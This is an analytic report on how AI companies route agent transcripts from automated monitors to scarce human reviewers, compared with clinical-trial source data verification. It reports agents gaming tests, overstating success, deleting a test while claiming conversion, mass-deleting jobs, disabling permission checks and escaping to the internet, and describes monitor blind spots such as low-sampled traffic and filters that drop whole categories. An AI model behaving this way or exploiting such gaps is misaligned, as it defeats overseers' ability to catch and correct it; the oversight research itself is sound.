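# Choosing which AI agent actions people examine when automated review covers them all

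## The problem of scarce human review, in AI companies and in clinical trials

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing code or sending messages. The companies that develop the most capable models also use them heavily in their own research. An agent's work on one task is called a session, and each session produces a transcript of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. Agents sometimes cheat on a task, work around a security rule or misreport what they did, so someone ought to read the transcripts. No company has the staff to do that, so companies have another AI model do it. This automated reviewer reads sessions or single actions and flags whatever looks suspicious. Companies mostly call it a monitor, though in clinical trials a monitor is a person.

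People review very little of what AI agents do inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines figures published by two companies, drawing partly on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. On its most-used internal platform, the automated reviewer flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The reviewer flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that the platform produces 50 to 100 million a week and that people read one in every one or two million. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went on to further review.

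Hiring more readers would help only a little. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their own agents produce. That estimate covers ordinary reading by the person who set the task. A deep examination, in which a trained person reads a whole session with its context and records a judgement, takes much longer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research went through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), they planned two days on site but spent six, and the AI tools that did much of the reading cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript with the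 message-board reading included.

The people who oversee agents have to choose what to read. Medical research has faced a similar problem for decades. Many clinical trials used to have people check every reported value by hand. Some now check only a selection, and researchers have measured what those partial checks missed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that nobody has published a comparable measurement for human review of AI agents.

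### Coverage, examination and prevention

A company that announces it monitors all its agents could mean several quite different things.

A claim about automated review may concern coverage, the share of sessions that the reviewer reads at all. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) treat coverage and detection as separate claims for outside evaluators to test. They are right to separate the two, since even a perfect reviewer catches nothing on a platform that isn't connected to it. Published coverage claims have such gaps. Anthropic's figures apply to one platform, and OpenAI claims to cover "most" of its deployment settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended after-the-fact review to most other internal use of its frontier agents. At tens of millions of sessions a week, covering "most" of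 them can still leave a great many unread.

People examine only a tiny share of sessions, even where automated review covers them all. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which people look at what the automated reviewer flagged. Nobody sees the sessions it doesn't flag, unless people also examine a random sample of them. To estimate how many problems the review misses, companies plant test cases, which are sessions constructed with a known problem, and see whether the review catches them.

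In the arrangement GovAI describes, review happens offline, after the agent has acted. An automated reviewer can also check an action before it takes effect and block it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this a core approach. People can rarely do that job at an agent's speed, even when they respond quickly by human standards. In one incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues recount, the automated reviewer flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run ended two and a half hours after that.

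A deep examination of a session therefore prevents little of the harm in that session. It is useful mostly because people learn whether the flag was right, how the agent got as far as it did, and how often such things happen.

### Why a good automated reviewer still produces mostly false flags

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real problems that a check catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. A reviewer can have high recall but low precision, usually because the base rate, meaning how often real problems occur in everything under review, is low.

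Suppose an automated reviewer checks a million sessions, catching 94% of real problems and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless sessions. These rates are realistic, since Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported them in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* for a Claude model that checks its own conversations for misuse by users. However, they hold only for high-priority conversations, and the model caught 78% of all potentially harmful ones. The results were also measured against a stronger classifier's verdicts rather than a person's judgement of each case.

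| Real problems in 1,000,000 sessions | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (1 in 50) | 18,800 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 (1 in 1,000,000) | about 1 | about 10,000 | 0.01% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. A team that reads 50 of the reviewer's flags a week, picked at random, would find about 33 real problems a week in the top row, roughly one every two weeks in the middle row, and about one every four years in the bottom row.

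Ordinary misconduct sits near the top of the table. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe overstatement of success, each in around 2% of sessions. The worst events belong at the bottom of the table or below it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had got out onto the open internet, and it flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even if each of the four models it found had left a hundred incriminating transcripts, fewer than one transcript in a million would be incriminating.

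A company can make its automated reviewer flag less, but the reviewer then misses more real problems. Anthropic evidently does make its reviewer flag less, since a flag rate of one or two per thousand is too low for a 1% false-positive rate. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran several models over agent transcripts that people had already labelled. With false flags allowed on 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a test and around 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Catching more of the remaining cases meant sifting through more false alarms.

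Adjusting the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing another. A company can also divide its sessions into strata before anyone picks what to read. Sessions in a stratum have something in common, such as what the agent was able to change. Reviewers can then read more sessions from the strata where missing a problem would do the most harm.

### How people check a clinical trial

A large clinical trial tests a treatment on hundreds or thousands of participants at many hospitals and clinics, called sites. The sponsor, often a drug company or a university, is responsible for the whole trial but does not treat the participants. Staff at each site keep source records, such as medical records, of what happens to participants. They then copy the values the trial needs into a case report form, and the sponsor receives this form rather than the source records. Staff mistype some numbers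 and leave out some values when they copy.

Sponsors therefore send monitors to the sites. Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring in practice*, surveyed the UK's registered academic trial units. A visit typically took one day at 27 of the 34 units and needed one person at 27. In that day the monitor compares forms with records, reviews the consent papers, checks that the site's file is complete and finds out whether staff understand the procedures.

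In source data verification (SDV), reviewers compare the reported data with the original medical record. In source data review (SDR), they read the record itself to judge whether the site conducted the trial properly. If a participant signed the consent form the day after the first dose and the site copied both dates correctly, SDV would find no discrepancy, but SDR would reveal that the participant received a trial drug before agreeing to it.

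In central monitoring, staff at the trial's office check the data from all sites without visiting them. They look for oddities, often with statistical methods, such as a site where everyone's blood pressure is nearly the same. A trigger is a warning sign, fixed in advance, that prompts a monitor to visit a site. Of the 34 units in the survey, 31 used triggers, and none let software alone decide which sites to visit. Risk-based monitoring is the general name for oversight that concentrates human checking on the data, sites and procedures where errors matter most.

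Clinical trial monitors grade their findings by severity. Roughly, a major finding is a violation that could harm participants or the trustworthiness of the results, and a critical finding is one that has seriously endangered either. Each study sets its own definitions, so counts from different studies aren't directly comparable. To decide whether lighter checking is good enough, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

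### Why trials came to verify every record

Commercial trials long used 100% source data verification (SDV) as normal practice, meaning that a person compared every reported value with its source. No general rule required this. The 2016 edition of the international guideline on good clinical practice, quoted by Love and colleagues, lets the sponsor choose site visits, a mix of site visits and central monitoring, or central monitoring alone if the sponsor justifies it. Publicly funded trials had always checked less because they could not afford more.

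The habit of verifying all trial data against the source was understandable. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues note in *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research* that copying from medical records has the largest error rate of any step in processing trial data, so it was the obvious step to check. Fraud was another reason. After investigators found it in a large American group of breast and bowel cancer trials, the National Institutes of Health tightened its monitoring requirements. Full verification also let sponsors say simply that they had checked all the data against the source.

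Duke University's *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019), the summary of a workshop with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the reasons people in the industry gave for continuing 100% source data verification (SDV). Sponsors and their contractors used the amount of SDV to price contracts and compare sites. Many believed that reviewing everything was the best way to minimise risk, and organisations feared being the first to stop. By then, large companies were moving away from the practice. Only one of 18 members of the industry group TransCelerate still required 100% SDV, though one participant remarked that it remained common among smaller sponsors.

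The estimates that Hamidi and colleagues collected put SDV at 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial and at 46% of monitors' time on site. The workshop summary puts it at about 25% of the budget for phase 3 trials, the large late-stage ones, and attributes that figure to a single calculation. The exact share is uncertain, but trials are very expensive, and even the low estimates put SDV at about a quarter of the cost.

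Hamidi and colleagues also identify the flaw in the sponsors' simple statement. People went from "all data were verified" to "therefore the data are correct", although the verifiers made mistakes too and hardly anyone had measured how many. People could make the same mistake when told that an AI model has read every session.

### How far the comparison holds

| Clinical trial | AI company | Where the match is loose |
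|---|---|---|
| Site | Agent | A site is a lasting team of people. Agents are many copies of a few models, so one fault can recur in thousands of sessions. |
| Source record | Transcript | Site staff write the record. Software logs an agent's actions as they happen. |
| Case report form | The agent's own summary of its work | Sponsors analyse the form. A company can skip the summary and go to the transcript. |
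| Central monitoring | Automated review | Central monitors work from the reported data. The automated reviewer reads the transcript itself. |
| Site visit | Deep examination | A visit takes in many participants and a conversation with staff. A deep examination takes in one session. |

The row on central monitoring matters most. AI companies start from a better position here than trials did, because central monitors may have no way to notice an event that a site never enters on the form, whereas an automated reviewer has the whole transcript. In one of Zhang's sessions, a coding agent announced that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. The announcement looks fine on its own, but the transcript shows the deletion.

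In one respect, AI companies start from a worse position than clinical trials did. Trials cut back from complete human checking, so researchers could compare partial checking with complete checking. No AI company has ever had people read everything its agents do, so it has no complete human review to use for that comparison.

Beyond these mismatches, three differences could make the trial results a poor guide. One is that problems are probably much rarer in agent sessions than in trials. At the Duke workshop, the FDA reported that 19% of its clinical inspection summaries contained recommendations for further assessment of data quality or participant protection. An inspection covers much more than a session, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap between one in five inspections and one in a million sessions. A selection method that works well on common problems may find none of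 the rare ones.

Another difference is concealment. Most of what SDV corrects is clerical error, not an attempt to fool the monitor. The cancer-trial fraud shows that deception happens in trials too, but it may be the central problem with AI agents, because an agent that pursues something its developer does not want has a reason to look harmless to whatever reads its transcript. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

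The last difference is speed. Of the 35 UK trial units that reported how often they ran central monitoring, 20 did so at least once a month. Finding a problem at a site within a month is often soon enough, because the trial can retrain staff and leave the doubtful data out of the analysis. An agent can do damage within minutes, and people may still discover it late. In August, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts turned up an incident from January.

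## How AI companies pass agent activity from automated review to people

Companies use automated reviewers to check some actions before they take effect and to read transcripts afterwards, so an action that passed the first check may still be reviewed later.

### Holding an action until the reviewer approves it

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can read files, edit the ones in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission to do anything else, such as fetch a web page. Users used to have to either approve each request themselves or switch the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a third option, called Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent decides whether to approve each request.

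The old choice tried users' patience and weakened security. Some users switched the restrictions off. A sizeable minority at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to do. Others approved commands without understanding them, sometimes because they were tired of reviewing requests.

When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, Auto-review judges the request by what the user wanted, the security policy, the context and the damage the action could do. It is meant to stop serious harm that is hard to undo: leaking data or passwords, deleting data, weakening security settings, running untrusted code, or following instructions from a web page that conflict with the user's. It generally allows risky actions that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent because Codex has a task to finish, which creates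 pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person therefore had 3 decisions to make instead of 720, in line with the roughly 200-fold drop in interruptions that OpenAI reports.

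Each denial comes with a reason, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable alternative without help. After repeated denials, the system automatically stops the session. OpenAI added this stop to discourage Codex from gaming the reviewer.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. This measures usability, since it shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions users would approve. It is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI says users sometimes approved things they did not understand.

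For safety, the team needed other material, since real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It used existing benchmarks and constructed cases.

| Safety test | Share that Auto-review denied |
|---|---|
| An overeager agent moves data it shouldn't, weakens security or does something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Hostile text tries to make the agent run code, expose secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
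| The same attacks, plus destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard benchmark sessions, where denying any one action counts as success | 96.1% |

Auto-review let most of the cases in the third row through as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed, so they are not very worried about that row. The first row is more troubling because nearly one in ten overeager actions got through, and that group includes irreversible actions, which a later review would catch too late.

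OpenAI does not offer Auto-review as a guarantee or as protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Auto-review also does not check the 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox.

A reviewer that judges one request at a time can also miss trouble that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added a reviewer that follows the whole session and can pause the model and alert the user. The user then decides whether the model may continue, although the user is also the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably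 more than the earlier safeguards had, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test was generous because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those same failures in mind.

OpenAI also checks finished code before it joins the shared codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every change proposed inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. The model has higher recall but lower precision when asked for every possible issue than when asked only for serious bugs. Trębacz had already noticed developers starting to treat a favourable review as if it showed the code was safe.

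### Recording sessions and choosing what the reviewer reads

Reviewing agent activity after the fact requires a record of it. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of review. Its list does not include Google DeepMind. Anthropic has given the most detail, including about its failures.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record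 to confirm this.

The same document describes a second failure, which Anthropic could repair later because it had kept transcripts. For eleven months, a setting that switched off a misuse filter on contractors' traffic also switched off the log of what the filter would have flagged. Anthropic afterwards ran another model over the transcripts. Apart from deliberate safety tests, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

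An automated reviewer may not read every recorded session. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026, describes two automated reviewers. One reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, meaning all the input the model had when it produced the output. Both cover most internal users, but at very different rates.

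| Internal traffic | What the reviewer reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges in which an agent acts, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
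| An extra sample of all traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |
| Whatever the output-only reviewer flagged | Prompt and output | All |

The percentages apply to single exchanges with the model, and a session usually contains many. If a session has ten exchanges and the reviewer has an independent 25% chance of reading each, it will read at least one 94% of the time. A prompt also usually includes earlier parts of the session, so one late exchange can show much of what came before. The rates were similar in August, when roughly half of all text from agent software reached the fuller reviewer at some point.

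At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the reviewer would read something from a ten-exchange session only 2% of the time. According to the blogger's interpretation, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk occurred in traffic sampled at that rate. The company had reviewed traffic most thoroughly where most of its agents work, which is sensible if problems are spread evenly, but these incidents were not.

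Some problems don't show up in any single exchange. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time, which is one reason it wants to keep the data from its most capable models for 30 days.

Training needs separate treatment. The pipeline in the Mythos Preview report did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, or most evaluations. Other reviewers watched the training. Later in 2026 Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built an additional classifier for them. It had to modify the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Ordinary use doesn't raise quite the same problem, because a flag there doesn't automatically change the model.

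### From a flag to a human reader

In the Mythos Preview report, the output-only reviewer flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read, and the fuller reviewer flagged 1%. The fuller reviewer had flagged 0.3% until Anthropic let it reason in writing before giving a verdict.

A later stage removes common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of the fuller reviewer's flags. Of every 100,000 exchanges this reviewer reads, about 1,000 are flagged and about 50 remain after this stage. Another tool summarises the remaining exchanges, first in pieces and then as a whole, and sends a researcher around 30 summaries a week. Across both reviewers, people read about 50 sessions a week.

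The number was still about 50 in August. It seems to reflect how much time the researchers have, and it is probably a poor measure of how much suspicious activity there is.

The filter therefore influences what people see at least as much as the first reviewer does. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The reviewer flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person, though Anthropic would have liked to know about them. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filter focuses on the routes to catastrophe that most worry the company, and an accidental mass deletion isn't on any of them. The pipeline did show people several of the most important dangerous actions from the same period, along with some cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed.

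OpenAI uses even more automation before its staff get involved. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a process that starts with probes that read the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and then an automated investigation. People respond after that. This order makes sense if each layer takes more compute than the one before, since only a check that takes little compute can run on everything.

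Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also began with a simple check, a scan for signs such as public network addresses, which left about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to review. Staff had already found the January incident by then. They found it in August while putting together transcripts to share with METR, because an earlier, narrower search had missed a whole set of transcripts of runs with internet access. The seven-month delay therefore had little to do with any reviewer's judgement, since no reviewer had been given the right transcripts.

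The person who receives a flag has to decide whether it is right, which can take a while. Trębacz recalled that more than once a comment from OpenAI's code reviewer seemed wrong but turned out to be correct after an hour of digging. Someone who reads 50 sessions a week alongside other research may not have time to investigate a flag for that long.

### Escalation and response

When something worries a reader at Anthropic, staff report it on the company's internal messaging system and discuss how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem than for a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. They have set one up for models that cheat to get a high score. This is a reasonable way to spend people's time, as long as someone can tell from one or two examples where a failure might lead.

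After an investigation, staff may reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions and reverse those, tighten security or the automated reviewer, and eventually change how the company trains its models. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations work. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment, but not necessarily subtle misalignment, where the evidence is ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. It was published in September 2026 with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI also treats the review of internal use as a way to measure how its models behave. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

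### Measuring recall with planted test cases

Counting the correct flags doesn't reveal the problems that nobody noticed, so a company uses planted test cases to estimate recall. If staff plant 100 and the automated reviewer flags 90, its recall on that kind of case is 90%.

The share of problems a company appears to catch depends heavily on the stage at which it counts them. Suppose the automated reviewer reads half of all agent activity and flags 90% of the problems in it. The filter passes on 80% of those flags, and human readers recognise 90% of the real problems that reach them. Multiplying the four shares shows that people catch only 32% of all problems, even though the reviewer, the filter and the readers each flag, pass on or recognise at least 80% of the problems that reach them.

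GovAI has criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing figures that don't let outsiders work out how well the whole process performs, from automated flagging to human review. Anthropic had reported how often its automated reviewers flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those get past the later filters to a person. OpenAI had reported that its automated reviewer flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases, because the reviewer could match them and still miss everything that is hard to see. GovAI wants both companies to report what reaches human review and how long detection takes.

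The Mythos Preview report describes a small test in which Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. Four reached the stage where a researcher would see them. This is the right test, but with only five cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 30% to over 99%. Anthropic ran no such test on the filter behind its output-only reviewer. It also updates the filters regularly without measuring how each change affects recall, so the result may describe a version it has since replaced.

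OpenAI has moved on from the comparison that GovAI criticised. Its October description includes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current internal traffic, which can find problems that both the reviewer and the employees missed. To fully address GovAI's criticism, though, the tests have to follow each simulated attack all the way to a person.

Planted cases are also useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones. With written reasoning switched on, Anthropic's fuller reviewer flagged all of the constructed transcripts in a set that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour. It flagged five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk. The numbers are too small to prove that real cases are harder, but the difference is in the expected direction, since a person who writes a test case knows what the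 problem is and tends to make it visible. The output-only reviewer did worse on constructed material, flagging 72% of invented passages of misaligned reasoning. It sometimes failed to flag a passage in which the model considered a bad action and then decided against it.

Anthropic argues that it can accept imperfect recall because a misaligned model would probably misbehave more than once. The argument assumes that the model has many opportunities to misbehave and acts on each one independently, with the same probability. The chance that it misbehaves exactly once is then at most about 37%. In the remaining 63% or more of cases, the model either never misbehaves or does so at least twice, and repeated misbehavior gives the reviewer another chance to catch it.

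That 63% is less reassuring than it looks because more than half of it comes from cases where the model never acts. Among models that act at least once, about 42% would act again. But Anthropic says a model is unlikely to have exactly this worst-case probability, and repetition is more common at most other probabilities high enough to matter. The argument doesn't apply to a single act that does all its damage at once, and Anthropic makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks.

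Repetition also helps only if the pipeline can catch one occurrence after missing another. With the 32% recall in the example above, people would have an 86% chance of catching at least one of five independent occurrences. But the two mass deletions were similar, and the filter dropped both, probably for the same reason. If a filter misses a whole category of events, five occurrences may be no easier to catch than one.

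### Reviewers that read a model's internal activity

Most of these reviewers work from text, which may become less informative. Anthropic's researchers expect to catch fewer problems by reading outputs and written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

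While a model works, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise a particular pattern in them. OpenAI's first layer is this type of detector. A probe gives a score, but a person can't tell from the score what the model was doing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for turning a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the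 method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this, so a person reading the transcripts could not have known.

The training rewards a description only for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true or even readable. But the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models the team measured, and the researchers confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

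Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. People can check a flagged command by finding it in the transcript, but if a monitor flags a thought that the model never wrote down, the transcript may contain nothing to confirm or refute it. The person checking the flag then needs a researcher with access to the model's activations.

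## What checking every record found in clinical trials

Trial sponsors can measure what people find when they check nearly every value, because their software keeps a history of the changes.

### How many values people corrected

The largest count comes from Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. They used the records of Medidata, a company that sells software for running trials, and selected 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. Each trial had at least 30% of its data verified, and they counted only values that a monitor had verified at least once.

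Monitors often wrote their questions on paper instead of entering them in the software, so the researchers had to work out from timing which corrections came from source data verification (SDV). They counted a correction if site staff made it while a monitor's SDV query was open. They also counted it if staff made it within a set period after a monitor had verified data from the same patient visit, provided no other query could explain it. For example, if a site changed a patient's weight from 97 to 79 kilograms soon after a monitor verified data from that visit, and nobody else had asked about the weight, the researchers attributed the correction to SDV.

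Sites corrected 3.7% of the values they had entered. Automatic software queries prompted corrections to 1.4% of values, source data verification (SDV) to 1.1%, and all other checks to 1.2%. The SDV figure is the median across trials, and was 2.7% for cancer trials and 0.5% for pharmacokinetic trials, which study how the body absorbs and clears a drug.

Timing can show that a correction followed a monitor's check, but not that the check caused it. Later checks might also have caught some of the same errors, so 1.1% may overstate how many corrections the trials would have missed without SDV. But the researchers couldn't separate important values from trivial ones, and 1.1% of a million values is 11,000 corrections, a few of which could matter a lot. A low correction rate could also mean either that sites made few errors or that monitors missed many.

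Sheetz and colleagues concluded that source data verification (SDV) has a negligible effect on data quality, but their counts are more persuasive than that conclusion. Seven of the ten authors worked for drug companies, which pay for SDV, and the other three worked for Medidata. They wrote the paper for TransCelerate, an industry group that had endorsed risk-based monitoring the year before. The authors declared no conflicts of interest.

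A recent trial outside the drug industry produced an even lower figure. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes I-SPY COVID, a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 that ran without site visits or SDV because of the pandemic. After the trial had stopped testing the drugs, a federal funder asked for verification. Monitors checked 340,532 values from 333 of the 1,111 patients, and 0.36% of the values changed. The work took about 61,000 hours, cost $6.1 million (nearly $5,000 per changed value), and altered no conclusion about any drug. The trial's own team did this evaluation, and the sites and monitors chose which patients to check, so they may have picked those with the tidiest records.

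### Events that nobody had entered

Sheetz and colleagues counted missing adverse events separately. An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In the median trial, sites entered 7.5% of their adverse events within a day of a monitor's first check of the relevant visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Serious events were probably missing less often because sites have a specific duty to report them.

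If the monitors' visits revealed these events, complete checking is much better at finding missing events than at correcting wrong values. But the timing evidence is weaker here, because events may have been entered for other reasons. A laboratory may have returned its results late, or a doctor may have waited for more information before recording a diagnosis. Someone else at the sponsor may have asked why a participant was taking a new medicine when the form mentioned no illness. Some events that monitors did find may also have been entered after the week ended. Sheetz and colleagues could not say how many events only a visit would have revealed.

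People working remotely can find a missing measurement much more easily than a missing event. The trial's plan lists every visit and what staff should measure at it, so software can detect a missing blood pressure reading. The plan can't list events such as seizures in advance. A form with no seizure on it looks the same whether the participant had none or the site failed to report one, and someone has to open the medical record to find out. Central monitors can identify sites that report unusually few events, but they can't tell from the low count which events are missing.

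I-SPY COVID reduced this problem with a daily checklist. Staff had to assess whether each patient had suffered any of several common complications, such as a collapsed lung or a blood clot in the lung, so a site could no longer leave out one of these events just by not filling in a form. When monitors later verified the data, they had sites complete 11 new adverse event forms, but the checklist or laboratory results had already captured nine of those events. The other two, a gastrointestinal bleed and a mild heart attack, were recorded nowhere else and made up about 1% of the adverse events among the patients checked.

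AI companies can catch some omissions more easily, because the transcript shows what an agent left out of its summary. But a reviewer can't read a session that nobody logged, as happened with the Anthropic employee whose agents deleted jobs on a cluster. A company could look for such gaps by comparing the number of sessions its computers ran with the number of transcripts it received.

An agent can also omit a step it should have taken, such as asking for permission or running a test, even when the transcript is complete. A reviewer that scores actions one at a time has no action to score for the missing step. One possible remedy, based on I-SPY's checklist, is to have the reviewer answer a fixed set of questions about every session, including whether the agent had permission for each major change.

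### Accurate records of poor conduct

A site can copy every value correctly and still run the trial badly. To find out how often monitoring misses each kind of problem, Sheetz and colleagues collected major and critical audit findings from eight drug companies, covering January 2012 to May 2014. The companies reported their most common types of finding and assigned each finding to one area: SDV, source data review (SDR), the lead investigator's oversight of the site, or something else.

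| What the finding concerned | Findings | SDV | SDR | Investigator oversight | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies in supporting records | 109 | 84 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Records that did not substantiate the data | 280 | 9 | 229 | 33 | 9 |
| Informed consent and patients' rights | 174 | 0 | 71 | 28 | 75 |
| Collecting and reporting safety data | 162 | 5 | 114 | 30 | 13 |
| Following the trial's protocol | 252 | 34 | 36 | 153 | 29 |
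| All findings, including types not shown | 1,376 | 157 | 540 | 390 | 289 |

Source data verification (SDV) accounted for 11% of the findings and source data review (SDR) for 39%. None of the 174 findings about consent and patients' rights related to SDV, which can't detect improper consent if the site copied the consent record correctly.

The 11% may be low partly because SDV worked. Auditors usually see what is left after monitors have done their work, and monitors at the time spent much of their effort on SDV, so they had probably already corrected many copying errors. The 11% therefore can't be used to estimate how many copying errors there would have been without SDV. The 39% is better evidence of what remains after verification, because those problems persisted in an industry that verified most of its data.

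Sheetz and colleagues also understate how serious the SDV findings were. They write that fewer than 1% were critical, but they counted nine critical findings among the 157, which is nearly 6%. The lower figure is nine as a share of all 1,376 findings. They do not report how many SDR findings were critical, so readers cannot tell which type included more critical findings.

A monitor who opens a record to verify one value may read the rest of it too. Hamidi and colleagues found that studies often could not separate the contributions of source data verification (SDV) and source data review (SDR), and in several, the people doing SDV had reportedly read the whole source. The corrections that Sheetz and colleagues counted have the same problem. Some of the benefit attributed to SDV in these studies may therefore come from reading the rest of the record.

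The distinction also applies to agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent reports that it deleted 40 old files. The transcript shows the same 40 deletions, so comparing the two reveals no error. But if the files belonged to another team that still needed them, the agent has done serious damage even though its report is accurate. To notice this, a reviewer has to know whose files they were and what the user had authority to delete. An AI company that automates the comparison of agents' reports with their actions has automated the equivalent of SDV, and it still needs a person or another system to judge the agent's conduct.

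### What complete verification missed

In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) studied a British trial of treatments for advanced cancer, with 533 patients at 75 centres. Towards the end of the trial, a small team of experienced monitors checked the important data for every patient against the hospital records and entered the results in a separate database. The researchers could therefore compare verified and unverified versions of the trial's data.

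The verified version was worse in some respects. The original data showed that four patients should not have been in the trial, three because their scans fell outside the permitted 30 days and one because of the type of cancer. The monitors missed all four. They found 125 scans that were missing from the original data but missed 35 that were in it. They also found 36 serious adverse events that the original lacked, but their version lacked 29 that the original contained. The last two numbers are rough because the two databases recorded serious events differently.

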